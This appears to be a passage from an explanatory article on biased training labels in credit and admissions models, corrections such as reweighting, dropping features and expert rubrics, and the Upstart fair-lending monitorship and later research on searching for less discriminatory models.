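Flipping labels did the most damage where other features were strong proxies for group membership. In the last two datasets, which have the weakest proxies, even flipping every good label in the disadvantaged group did not change the gap significantly.

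The models trained on those two datasets were still harmful. With all the labels flipped, the reoffending model correctly identified 7% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the White defendants who would not, down from 85%. The model could not tell the groups apart well enough to penalise only one, so it penalised both. Another type of model trained on the same data classed nobody as safe, so its gap between the groups was zero.

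The credit result is less precise than the others. Each test used a tenth of the German data, which included only about 11 young people who were good risks. The share of them that the model recognized fell from 82% to 54% when all their labels were flipped, which is too much to put down to chance. With 20% flipped, the gap grew from 7 points to 10, which could easily be chance.

Ceccon and colleagues also removed the most revealing features one at a time from the income and employment data, and the same flips then widened the gap less. This is better evidence that proxies matter than the comparison between datasets, which also differ in other ways, such as the size of the disadvantaged group.

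Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula that explains the pattern. If the label bias depends only on a person's group, the scores of two people with different features differ by

true difference + (label bias) × (difference in their chances of belonging to the group)

In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives the same 12-point penalty for South as the formula for omitted-variable bias. If the features contained no information about group, the bias would lower everyone's score equally.

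Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group is unlikely to help the group if the new labels contain the same errors. In the experiments, removing the group from the training data made little difference in most datasets when the labels were correct. When 20% of the group's good labels were flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

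### How a biased model can pass a fairness test

All of these measurements relied on correct test labels. A lender with only the officers' decisions would get different answers.

In the earlier example, of the 400 Bs who would repay, the officers denied exactly the 100 who had recently moved to the country. If the application form shows both who recently moved and who would default, one model can copy the officers' decisions exactly, and another can approve everyone who would repay.

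| | Copies the officers | Approves all who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among applicants the officers approved | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| Approval rate among applicants the officers denied | A 0%, B 0% | A 0%, B 50% |
| Approval rate among applicants who would repay | A 100%, B 75% | A 100%, B 100% |

The first row is the equal opportunity test as the lender would run it, and both models pass. A stricter test, *equalized odds*, also requires equal approval rates among the bad cases, which are in the second row. The biased model passes this test and the fair one fails, because 100 of the 200 Bs in the "bad" column are creditworthy people whom the officers turned away. The bias shows only in the last row, which the lender cannot compute.

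The equal opportunity test works better if the officers' mistakes are random. If they deny a random quarter of creditworthy Bs, the ones they approve are still typical of all creditworthy Bs. The model that used only neighbourhood approved 80% of the officer-approved As and 20% of the officer-approved Bs, which are also the true rates among people who would repay. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, a lender in this situation can recover the best rule by choosing the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased record. Requiring equalized odds would rule out the best rule, for the reason in the table.

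A test for equal approval rates, which needs no labels, would flag the model that copies the officers. But it would also flag that model if only 60% of Bs were creditworthy and the officers had made no mistakes.

### Giving some decisions more weight

Jiang and Nachum try to undo the bias by changing how much each past case counts in training. They assume that the correct labels satisfy a fairness condition, such as equal approval rates, and that the biased labels are as close to the correct ones as possible while breaking that condition by a given amount. Such labels would come from someone who tries to be accurate but is biased against one group. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

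With one disadvantaged group, the algorithm in effect assumes that the bias multiplied every member's odds of approval by the same unknown factor. It looks for the multiplier m that reverses this:

1. Train a model on the record, counting every case equally.
2. Compare the model's average score for the group with its average for everyone.
3. If the group's average is lower, raise m by an amount that depends on the shortfall. If it is higher, reduce m.
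4. Give the group's approved cases a weight of m/(1 + m) and its denied cases a weight of 1/(1 + m). Everyone else's cases get a weight of ½.
5. Retrain the model with these weights, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In the lending record, the officers approved 60% of Bs, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The correct rate is 80%, or 4 to 1, so m should settle at 4/1.5, or about 2.67. An approved B then has a weight of 0.73 and a denied B a weight of 0.27. A model trained with those weights on neighbourhood alone gives both South and North a score of 80%, which is the intended answer. The lender needs to know each past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use the applicant's group.

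The algorithm would do the same if only 60% of Bs were creditworthy and the officers had been right. The correct score for South would then be 64%, and the "corrected" model would overestimate it by 16 points. Only the assumption that both groups should have equal approval rates distinguishes the two cases.

The form of the bias also matters, because the method assumes that bias reduces the odds of approval by a fixed proportion. Suppose that Bs vary in risk and the officers denied a random quarter of the Bs they should have approved. This reduces the probability of approval, not the odds, by a fixed proportion. A very safe B with a 95% chance of deserving approval would have a 71% chance of being recorded as approved, and multiplying the odds by 2.67 would raise this to only 87%.

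Jiang and Nachum tested the method against known correct labels only on images of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as 2s, then told each correction method that 2s should make up 10% of the predictions. The uncorrected model identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly and the reweighted model 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels. The best of the other corrections, which built the 10% target into the training objective, reached 94.1%. Jiang and Nachum had supplied the right proportion of 2s, but a lender does not usually know what proportion of each group it should approve.

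They also tried the method on the German credit data, dividing borrowers at age 30. It reduced the departure from equal approval rates from 7.7 points to 1.4, while the error rate rose from 24.85% to 25.15%. Those error rates fit a test set of 330 people, so the difference is one borrower. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the test counts errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, the error rate doesn't measure what the lender cares about, and if they are correct, there was no label bias to remove.

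### Leaving a feature out

A simpler correction is to drop the features that carry the bias into the model. For squared error, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact expression for what happens to predictions of the true outcome when a modeller adds a feature:

change in error = (improvement in predicting the label) − 2 × (covariance of the new score with the true outcome)

Both terms compare people who match on all the other features. The improvement in predicting the label counts against the new feature, because it measures how far the feature moves the scores. Moving the scores is worthwhile only if enough of the movement is toward the true outcome.

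In the neighbourhood example, adding neighbourhood to the model reduces the squared error in predicting the officers' decisions from 0.2100 to 0.2064. Neighbourhood has no connection with repayment, so the covariance is zero, and the error in predicting repayment rises by the same 0.0036.

The expression also gives a rule for a model whose only feature has two values. The feature helps only if the true gap between the two groups is more than half the recorded gap. The officers' approval rates differ by 12 points between South and North. If true repayment rates differed by more than 6 points in the same direction, the lender should keep neighbourhood in the model even though the officers' record exaggerates the difference.

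When a score is linear in a feature, a modeller can compare the feature's correlations with the label and with the true outcome among people who match on the other features. If the correlations have opposite signs, the model does better without the feature. In an example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Including the area therefore improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime.

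Something similar could happen with credit files. Suppose some lenders report every late payment and others report only a few. If two borrowers have the same number of reported late payments, the one whose lender reports them all has probably missed fewer, but more of that borrower's future misses will be reported. Adding each borrower's lender to a model would therefore improve its predictions of reported late payments but worsen its predictions of actual ones.

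Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on records of 25,918 felony arrests from an American county. They simulated the offences, so the test can show only what follows from various assumptions about crime. Dropping location helped when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same arrest record, and hurt when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

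Their health-care test is more informative because the data include a better measure of the outcome. They used an artificial copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data, which preserves the statistical patterns but protects patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict cost. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. But both models still predicted cost, which is the wrong target. Where a better measure exists, changing the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is a more direct remedy.

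If label errors are random and unrelated to any feature, the usual advice is right and extra features generally help. A modeller therefore needs to know something about how the errors arose before deciding which features to remove.

### Scoring applications on stated criteria

Isley and colleagues reverse the procedure by asking experts what should count and giving the model only those features. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, not on loans. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, up to 2.5 points each way, and trained models on the altered scores.

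The standard approach gives the model *text embeddings*, long lists of numbers a language model produces to summarise a document. A model could guess applicants' gender from these almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. By the formula above, at the highest level of added bias, changing only the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application would change its predicted score by nearly 4 points. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would admit almost no women. Even when names and pronouns were replaced with neutral ones before the embeddings were made, a model could still guess gender with an AUC of 0.81.

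For the alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 criteria, and a language model scored every application on each one. Most criteria concerned transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects. The rest covered recommendation letters, essays and work history. A model could predict gender from these scores with an AUC of only 0.62.

Changing the signs of gender had almost no effect on the rubric model's predictions, however much bias the researchers added. The rubric model also chose the most women and the applicants with the highest original scores at every level of bias. Averaging over groups, the method Tenev adapted for mortgages, produced a weaker class with fewer women. The embedding model predicted the altered scores more accurately than the rubric model, so a school that chose between them by their accuracy on its own biased records would have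 picked the wrong one.

The test somewhat favoured the rubric, because the researchers developed it with the same admissions office whose scores they treated as correct, and they looked for missing criteria when early predictions differed greatly from the officers' judgments. They also ran a more independent check using the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024. When they added bias to these grades, the rubric model still selected students with better real grades than the embedding model did. However, grades exist only for students who enrolled, so this check has the selective labels problem.

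Isley and colleagues show that the method can still learn a bias tied to information in the rubric. They added an advantage for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric lists applicants' subjects, so the model learned to reward those three. As the advantage grew, the quality of the admitted class declined and eventually fell below that of the class the embedding model admitted. The researchers had exempted these subjects from the usual penalty on large weights, which made the bias easier to learn, but a real model could make the same mistake.

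Credit models may benefit less from a rubric than admissions models, because most credit models already use a limited set of financial features. The German data contain information a loan officer might put in a rubric, such as savings, housing and length of employment, and those features predicted age with an AUC of 0.79. A rubric seems more promising for the written parts of an application, such as a small firm's business plan or an officer's interview notes.

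### How much bias to correct

Each correction depends on information that the biased record lacks. Reweighting requires knowing a condition that the correct labels satisfy, dropping a feature requires some idea of how it relates to the true outcome, and a rubric requires experts who know which criteria are legitimate.

In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), the modeller states explicitly how the bias works, for example that officers reject 10% of the creditworthy applicants from a poor neighbourhood. A model of creditworthiness is then trained so that its predictions match the recorded labels once this bias is applied to them. The lender uses the predictions from before the bias is applied.

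The modeller has to supply the 10% rate of wrongful denials. If training estimates it together with creditworthiness, many different answers fit the data equally well, just as two different histories could explain the officers' record. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the rate from knowledge of the setting or estimate it from a small set of cases that have both biased and unbiased labels.

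A small sample can be enough to estimate how often the officers wrongly denied creditworthy Bs. Suppose the lender picks 100 of the 200 denied Bs at random and finds, from their loans elsewhere, that 50 were creditworthy. The true share among all 200 is then probably between 40% and 60%, or 80 to 120 people. The officers approved 300 creditworthy Bs, so they wrongly denied between 21% (80 of 380) and 29% (120 of 420) of all creditworthy Bs. That range is narrow enough to rule out zero mistakes. The estimate assumes that denied applicants found loans elsewhere on similar terms.

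Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside data. It measures how much better a model separates good cases from bad ones in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. Randomly flipped labels make a group's cases harder to separate, and the measure rose with the number of flips in nearly all of their datasets.

The measure could mislead a lender in both directions. Blattner and Nelson found that a credit score separated good and bad borrowers less well among minority applicants, although the default labels were not the cause. The measure would wrongly indicate biased labels in that case. If officers consistently turned away recent immigrants, a model with the date of arrival could predict the officers' decisions perfectly in both groups, and the measure would be zero despite the bias. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased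 data from accurate data about groups that really differ, and they set no threshold for when bias is excessive.

### The European Union's AI Act

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will give European lenders a legal reason to look for these problems. It will treat credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", among other harms, and take steps to detect and reduce them.

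Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how a provider should do this. A lender could count how many people from each group are in its data, run an equal opportunity test on held-back decisions, and find nothing wrong with a model that copies its loan officers' prejudice. The researchers recommend comparing several possible labels before choosing one. They also suggest that developers with only a little carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group save it for testing, since adding it to the training set is unlikely to change the model much.

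## Upstart: choosing among models that predict equally well

Correcting biased labels requires information that isn't in the record. But even a lender that trusts its labels can usually choose among many models that fit the record almost equally well. It may be able to pick one that approves more people from a disadvantaged group with little or no loss of accuracy. Between 2021 and 2024, a law firm tested this idea at Upstart, an American company that uses models to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors.

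### Why the record leaves a choice

For a given set of features, one score minimises log loss, but nearby scores do almost as well. If 80% of similar borrowers repaid, a score of 80% has an average loss of 0.500 and a score of 76% has a loss of 0.505, less than 1% more. With a cut-off of 78%, everyone with those features gets a loan at the first score and is refused at the second. Models also differ because modellers choose different features, or because training involves random steps. Researchers call the existence of different models that predict about equally well *model multiplicity* or *underspecification*, since the data do not determine which function to use.

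Coston and colleagues define the *set of good models* as every model f of the chosen type that satisfies

loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(f₀)

where f₀ is the lender's existing model and δ is the drop in fit that the lender will tolerate, such as 0.01.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay. Model 1 relies on the length of a person's credit history, which is short for many creditworthy applicants in group B. Model 2 relies on bank-account records, which are equally informative for both groups.

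| | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Model 2, A | Model 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 76 | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 66% | 75% | 75% |

Both models are right about 170 of the 200 applicants. Each approves 150 people, of whom 140 repay, so if the loans are alike, the lender earns the same either way. A lender that cares about equal approval rates can therefore choose Model 2 without earning less.

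Switching to Model 2 hurts some applicants, because it approves six fewer creditworthy As. American lawyers use the term *less discriminatory alternative* for a policy that meets the same business need with less harm to a protected group, but they disagree about what qualifies. Under the definition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group. Model 2 would not qualify, because it makes 15 mistakes about As, compared with 12 for Model 1.

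### How the review of Upstart began

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014, saying that unconventional data, including applicants' education, would help it approve people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund signed an agreement appointing the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. In 2020 the CFPB also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

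Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives the main test results, and the firm's final report of the same title (2024) explains how the review ended. The firm took no position on the Center's findings.

Upstart had grouped colleges by the average admissions-test scores of their incoming students. Before the monitor's testing began, it switched to the average income of their graduates, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If one of those colleges has graduates who earn $44,000, it is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. This removes the average difference between the two groups. But an applicant's score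 still depends partly on what other people from the same college earn, much as Earnest's scores once depended on whether people from the same college defaulted.

Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not test combinations of variables inside the model, which is a serious gap because several weak predictors of someone's group can reveal it when combined.

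The firm did find that Black applicants were approved less often than White applicants. It divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked for alternative models if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants was below 0.90 in all three quarters it reports on, from early 2021 to early 2022. No other group it tested fell below that level, and differences in interest rates were too small to meet the firm's threshold for concern. The public reports leave out the exact ratios, and the firm had to estimate applicants' race. It stressed that such disparities are common in credit models and do not prove a violation.

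### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

To find alternatives, the monitor's team dropped many combinations of variables and changed the training settings, retraining the model each time and measuring its error and approval ratios. The team ruled out models that created a substantial new disparity for another protected group. It also said it would not recommend a model that predicted another group's risk much less accurately, but it did not run that check on the alternative it came to favour.

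Two of the candidate models show what was possible. Upstart measures error on a confidential scale that combines the risks of default and early repayment, where lower numbers are better.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
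| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either alternative, because more people would have taken loans, but its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates may overstate that loss, because they assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every applicant, and the monitor had evidence that it overpredicted defaults.

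Relman Colfax concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default as well as the existing model, but not Model 4. Upstart had already replaced the existing model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart use the firm's method for future updates.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much less accurate an alternative model could be and still be acceptable. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary across different samples of borrowers. The standard error was 10 points, so the monitor proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart instead measures the difference in error between two models on the same borrowers.

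Suppose the existing model's error on five test samples is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every sample. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average of 505 is within one standard error of 500, so it passes the monitor's test. But it fails Upstart's test because it was worse on every sample.

Upstart seems to be right about the statistics. Much of the variation comes from some samples being harder to predict than others, which affects both models. The monitor's range also narrows with more testing, even though testing doesn't change how much less accurate one model is than the other. Relman Colfax calculated that the range would be closer to 5 points with 15 samples instead of five, although it thought that figure was probably too narrow.

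But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts of the data. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers only one quarter and the team had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables the alternative should drop.

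Upstart's own practice also implies that it can tolerate a small loss in predictive performance. It usually does not update a model for an improvement of less than one point, so it would have trouble arguing that a loss of half a point is unacceptable. If it accepts no measurable loss, it will rarely adopt an alternative, since it has already tuned its existing model to do well on that measure. Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing".

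The law does not settle how closely a fairer model must match the original's performance. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment-discrimination agency has suggested "comparably effective". Lenders' practices also vary widely, according to Upturn, one of the organisations behind *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). That study, which draws on 35 interviews, reports that some firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Upstart argues that it has less room than a bank because it depends on outside investors, who watch accuracy closely. That is a reason to accept a smaller loss of performance, but the argument would be easier to assess if Upstart stated its limit in terms of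 lost profit.

### What Upstart has done since

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It improved the disparate-impact tests it runs before each model update. It now also looks for alternatives when a group's approval ratio is below 0.90 and checks whether individual variables act as proxies. Upstart also proposed offering lower rates to applicants in disadvantaged areas, but the other parties and the monitor declined to endorse the plan. The company called the disparity for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement quoted by National Mortgage News in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

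Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes its newer method. The company trains its main model for accuracy alone and leaves it fixed. It then uses adversarial debiasing to train a second model, which adjusts the main model's scores while keeping them close to the originals. Upstart says this improves fairness significantly with little loss of accuracy. It dismisses dropping variables because it says this harms accuracy and does little for fairness, and it dismisses tuning as slow and costly. The monitor used those two techniques to find Model 2.

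Upstart gives no figures for the newer method, and the monitor did not check it. As of 2024, the company planned to use it only where a group's approval ratio was below 0.80, or where the ratio was below 0.90 and the model also overpredicted the group's defaults. Relman Colfax recommended using it whenever the ratio was below 0.90. Federal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has weakened since the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026.

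### Searching for the fairest good model

The monitor tried many models and kept the best. Coston and colleagues search more systematically, minimizing the gap between groups while keeping the loss under a fixed limit. Their algorithm trains a series of models, each time weighting the past cases by their effect on both the gap and the loss. If a model exceeds the limit, the next round puts more weight on the loss.

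They tested it on their partly simulated data, which were based on 7,414 personal-loan applications from new Commonwealth Bank customers. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The method narrowed the gap in predicted risk between poorer and richer areas, with an AUC similar to that of ordinary models. The test compared regions, so it does not show how the method would affect gaps between racial groups.

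A second test shows that choosing among models that predict about equally well can reduce a racial disparity but not always remove it. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its average prediction was 19.4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones. Among simple models with a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's, the gap ranged from 12.0 points higher for Black defendants to 6.0 points lower. But among defendants who did not reoffend, all of these models had a gap of at least 4.4 points.

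The algorithm usually returns a random mixture of two models. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that a rejected applicant could apply again and hope to get the other model. They instead search for a single linear formula that denies no larger a share of creditworthy applicants than the existing model and approves no larger a share of defaulters. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would let a lender make more of one kind of error if it made fewer of the other. Their method can also prove that no linear formula would do better on the data, which would be useful to a lender defending itself.

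They ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a less discriminatory model every time, though half of the audits allowed a little extra error. In data from FICO, they compared people with thin and thick credit files. The existing model's denial rates for creditworthy applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points between the two groups. The alternative reduced the difference to 3.3 points and made fewer errors of both kinds.

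### Gains that may disappear on new data

Those figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Gillis and colleagues fitted each alternative to the same data they used to measure it. In five of their six audits of the German credit data, the alternative approved every creditworthy borrower in the audit sample. The sample had only about 200 people and 56 features, so the alternative had almost certainly fitted its quirks. When the researchers tested their models on separate data, the improvements persisted in 15 of the 18 cases.

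In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that this problem affects any definition based only on past results. Someone suing a lender could propose a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, along with everyone who has applied since. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do well on future applicants.

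They also trained many versions of a model by changing the random seed or resampling the training data, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. On income data, choosing among 100 versions reduced the gap in selection rates by between 0.6 and 4.5 points, compared with the average version. Performance improved for random forests but fell for logistic regression. On the much smaller German credit data, no reduction was large enough to rule out chance.

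The version they picked often did not have the smallest gap on the new data. A lender that searches honestly will sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as evidence of bad faith.

They address two excuses a lender might give for not searching. One is that finding the least discriminatory model can take too much computation. They prove that this is true in general, but that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one.

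The other excuse is that equal approval rates must reduce accuracy. Let U be the share of creditworthy applicants approved, minus λ times the share of defaulters approved, where λ reflects the cost of a bad loan. A rule with equal approval rates and the same U exists if U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates. The first group has the higher rate. For two groups of 100 with repayment rates of 90% and 70%, and λ = 1, U* is 1 − 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.875. A model that approves 85% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters has a U of 0.45, far below the limit.

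The theorem refutes the claim that a trade-off is mathematically unavoidable at ordinary levels of accuracy. It is less useful to a lender than it seems, because it allows any rule, even one that requires knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a model using real features may not be able to match such a rule.

### Using race to choose a model

A lender must know or estimate applicants' groups to tell which of its models is least discriminatory. If it trains 100 models and picks the one that approves the most Black applicants, it has taken race into account. The CFPB cited this kind of behaviour as a reason for abandoning disparate impact.

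The reply is that the chosen model does not use race, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. In Laufer and colleagues' search, race also has no role in training any of the candidate models. The lender has to use some model, and if it ignores the effect on each group, a random seed may determine how many Black applicants get loans. This argument is persuasive for a choice among finished models, but less so for adversarial debiasing, where information about protected attributes shapes the scores. A court might treat the two differently.

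In practice, errors in estimated race can hide a real difference in racial disparity between two models, so a lender without reliable data on race may pick the model with the larger disparity.

### When the labels are biased

All these methods judge a model by how well it predicts the recorded label. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the trained model has a log loss of 0.602 on the officers' decisions. A model that scores everyone at 71% has a loss of 0.611, which is 1.5% higher, and it approves all 1,000 applicants. A lender that accepts a loss up to 2% higher could choose this model and stop turning away everyone in South, without knowing that its labels were biased. But a model that gives everyone the intended score of 80% has a loss of 0.639, 6% higher than the trained model's, so the lender would reject it.

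The more biased the labels are, the harder it is to correct the model without reducing its measured accuracy. If the officers had denied half of the creditworthy Bs instead of a quarter, giving both neighbourhoods the same score would raise the loss by at least 4.7%. The lender would then conclude that equal scores were too inaccurate.

Laufer and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, noting that someone suing a lender can challenge its data and its choice of label separately. The problem is smaller for Upstart, whose labels record repayment. But the monitor could test alternatives only on people whom Upstart had approved, so an alternative could not score better by approving good borrowers whom an earlier model had wrongly refused. A lender that doubts its labels should accept a larger drop in measured accuracy on its old records, then use a smaller set of better labels to choose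 among the candidate models.
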